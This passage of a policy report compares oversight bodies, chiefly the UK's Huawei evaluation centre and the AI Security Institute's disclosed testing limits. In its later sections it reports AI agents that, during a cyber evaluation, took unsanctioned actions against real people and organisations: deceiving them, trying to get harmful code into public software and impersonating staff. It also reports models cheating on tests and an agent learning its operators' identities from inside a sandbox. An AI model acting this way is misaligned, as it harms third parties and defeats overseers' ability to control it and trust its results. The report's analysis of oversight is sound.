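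The three bodies also differed in what they asked for. Blix named the powers his inspectors needed. Walton described a limit but asked for nothing, which left others to choose a remedy for whichever problem interested them. The NCUA named a specific power, but its request depended on who was in charge, and opponents can now quote its words against it.

One way to judge a remedy is to ask whether it would have exposed the original failure. With the Additional Protocol, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings on two hours' notice. They might still have missed Iraq's main enrichment plant, at another site, Tarmiya, unless somebody had told them where to look. An adviser to the surveillance court would almost certainly not have discovered Page's history with the CIA. An NCUA examiner might or might not have noticed poor cooling in a data centre, and suppliers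 that bank regulators examine have outages too. But in the earlier cyberattack, when suppliers would not say how many credit unions were affected, the agency could have demanded a list of them on the first day.

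## When limited assurance leads to restrictions: Huawei in the United Kingdom

The engineers who examined Huawei's telecoms equipment in Britain had the kind of access to a supplier that the NCUA wanted. Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of such equipment, gave them its source code. In July 2018 the board that oversaw the engineers announced that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks. Two years later the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. The two events are less closely linked than their order suggests.

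### A test centre that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and Huawei paid for it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. It had 30 staff in 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020.

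GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, supervised the technical work until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over. The NCSC agreed a yearly programme with the evaluation centre and the network operators, and wanted the centre to test every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre's staff tested products individually and studied how they worked together in an operator's network. They completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 42 in 2019. They normally reported a fault to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but could delay giving Huawei the details if the fault was serious enough to matter nationally, as they did in 2019.

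In 2014 the government added an oversight board to judge whether the centre was independent and competent. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, the operators and Huawei. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The board reported every year to the National Security Adviser, who then had to assure ministers, Parliament and the public that the risks were being managed.

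The board also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. They repeatedly found the arrangements effective, apart from minor lapses. In 2020, for example, Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested, though the board was satisfied that this did not affect the work.

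The audit did not cover the centre's technical skill or whether the whole arrangement was appropriate. The NCSC reviewed the centre's skill and called it world-class. But the NCSC also approved the centre's programme, and the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, so the yearly reports contained no outside judgement of whether the centre could do what the government needed.

### How the verdict changed

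For three years running, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded overall that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". This conclusion appears in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

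The board lowered its assurance in the *Annual Report 2018* (2018) and kept it at that level in the *Annual Report 2019* (2019) and the *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It stopped using the phrase "limited assurance" in the *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

| Report | Overall verdict | Huawei's progress on earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Not part of the verdict |
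| July 2018 | Only limited assurance that risks had been sufficiently mitigated | Disappointing |
| March 2019 | Only limited assurance that risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term | No material progress |
| September 2020 | The same as in 2019 | Limited progress |
| June 2021 | No stated level; the NCSC expected to give better assurance if a new security law worked as intended | Sustained progress on individual faults, but no overall improvement in quality |

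There was evidence of the problems before the board changed its verdict. In 2018, the board acknowledged that problems it had described the year before had already limited its assurance, although its 2017 verdict did not reflect this. The centre had set out many of the defects in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings. GCHQ had been asking the company to keep better track of its software since 2010.

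### Whether the engineers had read the right code

A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the version that machines in a telecoms network can execute. Engineers who have read the source code therefore need to know that the binary in the network came from it. They can check by compiling the code themselves and comparing the result with the binary Huawei supplies. The two binaries need not be identical, but the engineers must be able to explain any differences. The NCSC calls this binary equivalence.

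Huawei's products failed this check because the company could not reliably build the same binary twice. The centre found computers that still held material from earlier builds. It also found obsolete tools, and some of these tools could produce different results from the same code. Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre only part of the source code. When it sent the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than the old one.

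The centre and Huawei began with four products. By 2018 they could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, and Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project rather than a normal part of building software.

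A match would show only that the engineers had read the right code, and much of that code was poor. In 2018 they compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four releases. The newer version had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. The engineers also found that programmers had redefined a safe command to run an unsafe one, which made the code look more secure than it was.

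Some of these flaws could have let an attacker shut down part of a network or read users' traffic. The NCSC blamed basic engineering failures, which many kinds of attackers could exploit. It did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the flaws.

The board therefore had both of an auditor's grounds for qualifying an opinion. It said firmly that the problems were not due to the centre's staffing or skill. This is believable because the centre's engineers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The board could offer even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects well enough for the NCSC to tell Huawei how to fix them if necessary.

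But the centre's own capacity was limited, because few people had the necessary skills and could also pass the security vetting. Huawei's practices also added to the staff's work. In 2019 they had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. The board warned that Huawei's efforts to replace American components would require more hardware analysis, which could reduce the number of products the centre could assess.

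### Huawei's $2 billion promise

In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. The board said Huawei's response missed the point because it mostly described how the company's processes were meant to work. Huawei had four more weeks to improve the plan but made no substantive progress. It then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software across the company. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget "for as yet unspecified activities".

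A year later the centre found serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the programme. In 2019 it also found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in doing so, and the NCSC required the company to rewrite the code.

Huawei did better with specific repairs. Many of its circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system whose supplier was due to end normal support in 2020. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of these boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35 percent during 2020. A further 23 percent reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving a quarter still to fix. Huawei also repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. The board nevertheless found no overall improvement in quality that year, because the centre kept finding similar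 problems.

### From a cap to removal

The government published its first limits in January 2020, 18 months after the board first reported "limited assurance". NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of their networks, which controls traffic and handles sensitive functions. These suppliers could provide up to 35 percent of 5G and full-fibre access networks, which connect customers to the core. The NCSC also advised operators to keep such equipment away from certain sites important to national security, and to use a high-risk supplier only if the NCSC had designed a plan for managing it. The NCSC had designed such a plan only for Huawei, and the evaluation centre was an essential part of it.

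The advice was not legally binding and allowed Huawei to stay. American officials had been urging Britain to exclude the company, and 38 Conservative MPs backed an unsuccessful attempt in March 2020 to force high-risk suppliers out by the end of 2022.

The United States then made the NCSC's plan much harder to carry out. It had put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but Huawei coped by stockpiling parts and designing its own replacements, and the NCSC still thought the risk was manageable. On 15 May 2020, the US extended the restrictions to chips that other companies anywhere in the world made to Huawei's designs using American technology.

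In its analysis of the new rule, the NCSC said Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around generic chips or develop chips largely without American tools. It expected either change to make the equipment less secure. As part of Huawei's British subsidiary, the evaluation centre was also on the blacklist, so Huawei might be unable to send it the equipment and designs it needed. Even if the centre got them, it would have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as products. The NCSC doubted it could hire enough people, and thought the job might be impossible even if it did.

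The NCSC therefore advised operators not to buy 5G equipment affected by the sanctions, because it could "no longer offer sufficient assurance" that they could manage the risks. On 14 July 2020, 60 days after the American announcement, the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told the Commons that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and, by 2027, remove what they already had. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported that the decision would delay 5G by up to two years. The government went further than the NCSC, which had analysed new purchases and warned that removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks would be riskier than leaving existing equipment in place.

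The restrictions did not depend only on a lack of assurance. The NCSC warned that it might be unable to gain enough confidence in Huawei's new fibre broadband equipment either. But while mobile operators could choose between Nokia and Ericsson, Nokia was the only other large supplier of fibre equipment. Depending on one company seemed more dangerous than continuing to buy from Huawei for a short time.

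### The 2021 law and progress on removal

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the legal power to enforce these limits. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* explains that they can designate a supplier and direct operators on how to use its products if they consider this necessary for national security. In October 2022 they designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists the deadlines, including the end of 2023 for removing Huawei from network cores and the end of 2027 for removing it from 5G. Operators also had to stop installing sanctions-affected equipment in full-fibre networks.

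BT missed the deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network, though its mobile network, EE, had met the 35 percent cap for 5G, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). BT's technology chief said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026) that by March 2026 the company had removed Huawei equipment from all of its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network. The work has taken longer than expected elsewhere. In *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, Tarre (2026) reported one analyst's view that the replacement work had helped to push London's 5G behind that of other British cities.

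Outsiders can't easily check the industry's overall progress, and the public now knows less about compliance with the ban than it knew in 2019 about the faults in Huawei's software. Under the UK government's *Monitoring direction under s105Z12*, Ofcom collects figures from the operators, such as the share of their 5G sites that use Huawei equipment. It passes them to the Secretary of State, who decides whether operators have complied. In March 2026 somebody asked Ofcom whether the four big mobile companies had met each requirement. Ofcom replied in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it did not hold that information, that the responsible department would, and that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

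### How much the board's statements mattered

The timing suggests that the sanctions were the main cause of the ban. When ministers decided in January 2020 to let Huawei stay, they already had two reports from the board that offered only limited assurance. The board's next report came out two months after they reversed that decision. The board wrote in its foreword that it "had no input" into the 2020 decisions.

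The board's findings were only part of the official case against Huawei. The NCSC's advice lists five reasons for treating the company as high-risk: its large market share, Chinese law that could compel it to harm Britain, Chinese cyber attacks, poor engineering and the American sanctions. The NCSC quoted the board's 2018 and 2019 reports as evidence of the poor engineering. It also relied on them in its analysis of the sanctions, which required it to predict whether Huawei could quickly redesign complicated products without making them less secure. It wrote that the company's "historical software engineering does not give us confidence". A supplier with a better engineering record might have had more time to redesign its products.

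When ministers made the ban legally binding in 2022, they attributed it to the sanctions' effect on Huawei's supply chain. Low engineering quality was still among the reasons they gave in their consultation on the designation, *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*. Ministers concluded in the *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022) that the company's combined risks significantly exceeded those of other suppliers.

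None of these documents cites pressure from Washington or from Conservative MPs as a reason. Ministers had a motive to present the decision as technical, so the official reasons may understate the role of politics. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* argued that the United States had forced Britain into the decision. This is compatible with the NCSC's explanation, because the American sanctions both put pressure on Britain and created a real technical problem.

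Governments also restricted Chinese suppliers without any statement like the board's. In April 2018 the NCSC warned British operators against using ZTE, another Chinese supplier, which had no evaluation centre in Britain. In August Australia, which had no centre comparable to Huawei's in Britain, barred Huawei from its 5G networks. A ban therefore did not require public reports of limited assurance, and the evaluation centre may even have helped Huawei stay longer in Britain by giving the NCSC a way to manage the risk.

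The ban followed from the NCSC's admission in July 2020 that it might never be able to check the next generation of equipment. The board's admission in 2018 did not lead to the ban, and it concerned weaknesses in equipment that the centre understood fairly well. In November 2020, Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the blacklist, which solved part of the problem. The ban remained because the new owner could not supply more engineers or a way to assess unknown tools.

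### Clear wording without a fixed consequence

The board's statements were easy to use because it repeated almost the same sentence every year. A minister with no technical knowledge could see that the board was less confident in 2018 than in 2017. The reports also went to a named official who had to advise others on the risk, and they explained the verdict in enough detail for operators to act on it. All the board's members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the reports, so the company could not easily dismiss them as a hostile government's opinion.

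However, the scale was informal. The board's terms of reference did not define levels of assurance or set out what Huawei had to do to regain a higher one. When the phrase disappeared in 2021, readers could not tell whether the level had changed. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* misread the new wording, reporting that the board had found no overall improvement in three years, when that finding covered only 2020.

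A larger weakness was that nobody had decided in advance what would happen if the level of assurance fell. The board could advise but could not stop a sale. One operator installed Huawei software for handling text messages despite problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate. It had still not upgraded when the board reported in 2018. After that report, the government could have barred new Huawei products until the centre could match their code, but it continued to rely on advice to operators.

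A fixed consequence would have given Huawei's executives, and operators with a lot of Huawei equipment, more reason to resist an unfavourable verdict in a board that worked by consensus. An automatic ban could also have left fibre networks dependent on a single supplier. A pause on new products would have carried less risk than removing old ones, and Huawei would have known how to end it.

The arrangement also depended on Huawei's continued cooperation. In 2020, while Parliament was considering the new law, a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to test. The board insisted that no contract or negotiation should limit that choice. By then Huawei was fixing the faults that the centre reported, but fixing them could not free it from a ban that depended on American sanctions.

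## What AI safety institutes have disclosed and what followed

The engineers in Banbury could examine Huawei's source code only because Huawei supplied it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on AI companies in much the same way. AISI is a government research body, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, that tests the most advanced AI models for dangers to the public and national security. It runs evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These tests measure, for example, how well a model can attack a computer network or plan a biology experiment, and how hard its safeguards are to get round.

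*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, and that only new legislation could change that. Companies have nevertheless let it test many models before release. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. AISI has had a budget of about £66 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

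Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and gets about $10 million a year. It also works by agreement with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, in May 2026. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

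### What AISI's tests can miss

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of two years of testing on more than 30 systems. It reported that models were improving quickly in every area AISI tests. An appendix explained why the results might understate what the models can do. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of a particular task), and it does not give models as much computing power as they could use while they work. It also does not always build custom scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. A determined attacker might do more of this and get more out of the same model.

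In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the leading models' success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40 percent compared with a minimal scaffold. The difference has since shrunk, but AISI found it hard to say why.

A government can pay for more computing power and for staff to build scaffolds, but more money won't let it fine-tune a model if the company refuses. According to the appendix, success on controlled tasks also may not carry over to the real world, where cost and delays get in the way. This is a problem with the testing method, so a larger budget would help only if researchers found better tests to spend it on.

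The executive summary mentions none of these limits, although the introduction warns that AISI may be underestimating the models and refers readers to the appendix. The omission is a weakness in a document meant to guide policy. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that ministers will use the findings in policy decisions and hope that publishing them will build trust. The Trends Report also names no models or companies, so readers cannot tell which companies kept AISI from fine-tuning their models. The Huawei reports did identify the company whose code the engineers could not match.

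In July 2026 AISI again addressed computing power, arguing that nobody should interpret an estimate of a model's cyber risk without knowing the computing budget used to produce it. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The problem comes from the limit evaluators set on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can use in each attempt. Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a many-step task by itself, needs 50 million tokens to break into a simulated network. If the evaluators stop it at 10 million, they record a failure, but a criminal who pays for all 50 million could break into a similar real network.

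Tight test limits understate newer models' abilities the most, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) explains, so they can make a new model look closer to an old one than it is. They also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been five months, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later told Parliament (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. Models probably did start improving faster, but looser test limits can also make the trend steeper.

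Test results can also be too high. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it lacks.

Other tests have become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that by December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Such a result shows that the models have reached the level the test measures, but not how far above it they are. In the same month AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

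| What AISI disclosed | Kind of gap | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It often cannot fine-tune models | Access | Permission from companies, or a law |
| It limits the computing power models can use | Money and time | A larger budget, earlier access, more efficient tests |
| It does not always build custom scaffolds | Staff | More engineers |
| Controlled tasks may not predict real-world effects | Method | Research |
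| Models cheat in cyber tests | Method | Better test design and closer reading of results |
| Models are becoming harder to monitor | Method | Research |

Only the first of these depends mainly on the companies being tested. Publishing it gives them little to exploit, because they already know what they have withheld.

### The incident in July 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber test (*Incident Report*, 2026). To complete the task AISI had set them, agents had tried to deceive people and to get harmful code into public software. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

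The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks. AISI was comparing a new network with an older one, and ran seven models on them. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the companies' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped the test within about an hour.

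Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced one another. AISI said it could not tell how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

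AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI had also not instructed the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

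Unlike the gaps in the trends report, this one was solely AISI's responsibility, because AISI already had the means to close it. It was using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and did not need a new power from Parliament or access from a company to use them here.

AISI published within a week, although oversight bodies have good reason to keep quiet about such failures. Silence would have been risky because AISI had to warn GitHub, the software platform where agents had been active, and the other people affected. Some members of the public had also noticed something suspicious already. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, which made AISI's less embarrassing. AISI could still have released a much vaguer statement, but it chose to publish a technical report and a list of its own mistakes.

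The account is less convincing where AISI presents the incident as a success. AISI called the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it had emerged in a controlled evaluation. But AISI did not know what its agents were doing for up to three days. It conceded that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases and had depended on people being careful rather than on any technical barrier.

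AISI had also had some warning that its assumptions about its test environments were going out of date. In April 2026 it reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. That test concerned what an agent could learn about AISI, not what it might do on the open internet.

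Somebody else needs to check an oversight body's account of its own failure. AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that also evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope. METR knows the subject well, but it also has an interest in the outcome, because rules that follow from AISI's mistakes might apply to METR's own tests.

### Two months to repair the tests

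AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. AISI had also started monitoring tests as they run and had reassessed how it designs evaluations. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI described the changes as a first phase.

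*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still paused at that point. AISI continued other work, some of which grew out of the incident. On 28 September it published a new evaluation that looked for similar behaviour in simulations, and found it more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

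Few evaluators could afford all this. AISI had warned in August that, even without the cost of better security, the computing power needed for a good test was becoming a practical problem for many of them. Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, and companies release models so quickly that evaluators have less time to test them. AISI responded with a free tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money on computing, but a small organisation would still have to pay for live monitoring and network controls, probably without a national cyber agency to help.

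Smaller evaluators face the same danger. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not gain access to private data. These events came two months after AISI had published its lessons, so AISI's disclosure had not been enough to protect other organisations.

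### How the press, Parliament and ministers reacted

Early coverage focused on the models. Muncaster (2026) presented them as the culprits in its headline, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, and said in the summary beneath it that they had attacked real people. A day later, Dunton (2026) wrote in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the models "went rogue". He quoted AISI's acknowledgement that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and mentioned the faulty instructions, but did not mention that AISI had been slow to reconsider internet access.

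The two articles were gentler on AISI than AISI had been on itself. By contrast, when the Dutch financial regulator admitted its failure in 2016, newspapers were harsher on it than its own press release had been. AISI may have been lucky that it could also report AI models misbehaving, which is a more striking story than its own out-of-date security decision.

The political debate soon turned to whether testing should be compulsory. In early August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law could give AISI the access it lacks, but it would not have prevented the July incident, which involved models the companies had supplied voluntarily. If anything, a law that brought AISI more models with their filters switched off would make secure testing more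 important.

Parliament's questions were mostly about the companies. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not mention the incident at AISI, which had been public for a month.

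Narayan did mention AISI's incident three days later, in his written statement to Parliament. He grouped it with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This implicitly criticised AISI, though he went on to praise its work. AISI had defended its settings as common practice in frontier AI evaluations. Narayan and AISI can both be right if evaluators as a group had fallen behind ordinary security practice.

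The statement also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second is clearly relevant to what happened in July, but the money was part of a wider defence investment plan, and Narayan did not say that AISI's disclosure had prompted it or that AISI would receive any of it. He did give AISI more work, asking it to provide evidence and expertise as officials considered stronger cyber-security guidance for autonomous systems.

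Ministers still had not committed to new powers. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee began a long-term inquiry on 13 October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. The announcement, UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), cites whistleblowers' testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials as background to the inquiry, but not AISI's August report.

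AISI did not ask for new powers either. The day before the hearing, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which said that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. AISI invited companies to help develop better ones, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Hans Blix, by contrast, named the powers that nuclear inspectors needed. AISI has reason to be cautious, because ministers decide on legislation, and an institute that relies on companies' goodwill could lose some of it by asking for the power to compel them.

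The companies seem to have kept cooperating on the incident. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind. AISI said it would continue to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had much to gain from criticizing AISI, since their own agents had caused similar trouble that summer.

### The White House asks to go first

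On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gave the same reason. When asked to justify the policy, the official said it was "because they're American companies" and that the government had followed it with every new frontier model.

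The request came seven weeks after AISI's admission. The official did not give the incident as a reason, and none of the accounts of the request links the two, though a government might well hesitate to send its companies' most powerful models to a tester that had just lost control of some. The request also fits a broader American policy. Earlier in 2026, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan.

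The official's claim that this had always been the policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their release earlier in the year, which fits the claim only if US agencies had already finished with them or the policy had been looser in practice.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In its announcement, which Stan quotes, the company limited the model to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to give more partners access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. By Kelly's count, a second case of Anthropic not submitting a model for testing followed within the month.

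AISI can test the public version of a model on general sale, though it needs the company's help to switch off the filters. It has no access to models that only selected American organisations can use. Missing one of these models matters more than missing an ordinary one, because companies tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold during the first week, so the immediate loss of testing may have been small.

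The longer-term problem is that AISI had no say in the decision. Because of American sanctions in 2020, British engineers could not be confident of being able to check Huawei's next products. In 2026 an American request was enough to keep AISI from getting access to new models. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it would be less effective against a company that was obeying its own government or did not plan to sell the model in Britain.

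Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for private firms that test AI and do more research on ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. Both would remain useful if the Americans cut off access again. But this would broaden AISI's job, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Private testers would need access too, so they could not replace what AISI loses when a company withholds a model.

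### CAISI's small budget and its silence

CAISI has disclosed much less about its limits than AISI has, although it probably has more of them. If it spent its entire $10 million a year on testing models from the five companies Axios listed, it would have $2 million for each. Its leadership has also changed repeatedly since its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. AISI had a new director in 2026 as well, so turnover alone does not explain why AISI publishes so much more than CAISI.

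CAISI used to be more open. In late 2024, under its old name, it published joint reports with AISI on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 AISI published another joint assessment, on the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the leading American ones. CAISI has since stopped publishing its own reports. An institute that does not publish its results has no obvious place to explain what they leave out, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

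Members of Congress have asked CAISI questions, and one proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, but then withdrew it. Like the car safety agency's 2015 funding law, the amendment would not have supplied money by itself. Legislators who want to argue for that money have no public statement from CAISI of what it cannot test, and no estimate like the one the FDA's advisers supplied in 2008.

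Being as frank as AISI would not necessarily get CAISI a budget as large as AISI's. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, before the institute had tested anything or admitted to any limits. The generous budget may have made AISI more open, since investigating a test's weaknesses and writing them up takes staff time. British ministers also like to present AISI as a national achievement, which gives them a reason to publicise its work. CAISI belongs to an administration that spent its first year arguing against AI safety rules.

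CAISI gained access to models without admitting any gap in its capacity. Axios described the agreements of May 2026 as part of a sharp change at the White House, where officials had begun to worry about the security risks of powerful models. By September the White House wanted US agencies to see new models first. That month, the institute that had been most open about its failings was still waiting for permission to see them. As far as the public evidence shows, this had more to do with nationality than with the institute's openness.

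## How an AI safety institute can report its limits

A minister who read the summary of AISI's trends report but not the appendix on its limits could easily have put too much faith in a test that found no dangerous capability. How reassuring such a result is depends on how often the same test finds the capability in models that have it.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Before the test, the institute's experts think there is a 20 percent chance that it can. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that it wrongly finds the capability in 5 percent of models that lack it. Its detection rate is 60 percent, so it misses the capability in 40 percent of models that have it.

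The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 have the capability, and the test misses it in 80. Of the 800 without it, 760 get a clean result. After a clean result, the chance that a model has the capability is therefore:

80 ÷ (80 + 760) = about 9.5 percent

A reader who does not know the detection rate might assume it is 95 percent. The test would then miss only 10 of the 200, and the chance would be 10 ÷ (10 + 760), or about 1.3 percent, roughly a seventh of the true 9.5 percent. This difference can change a decision. If the capability would lead to £1 billion of damage, the expected damage is £95 million at 9.5 percent and £13 million at 1.3 percent. A safeguard that costs £50 million and prevents the damage is worth buying only in the first case.

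The institute seldom knows the detection rate, so it usually cannot publish it. To measure the rate, evaluators would need many models that they already know have the capability. They often discover a miss only when somebody gets more out of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show the least a model can do, but not the most.

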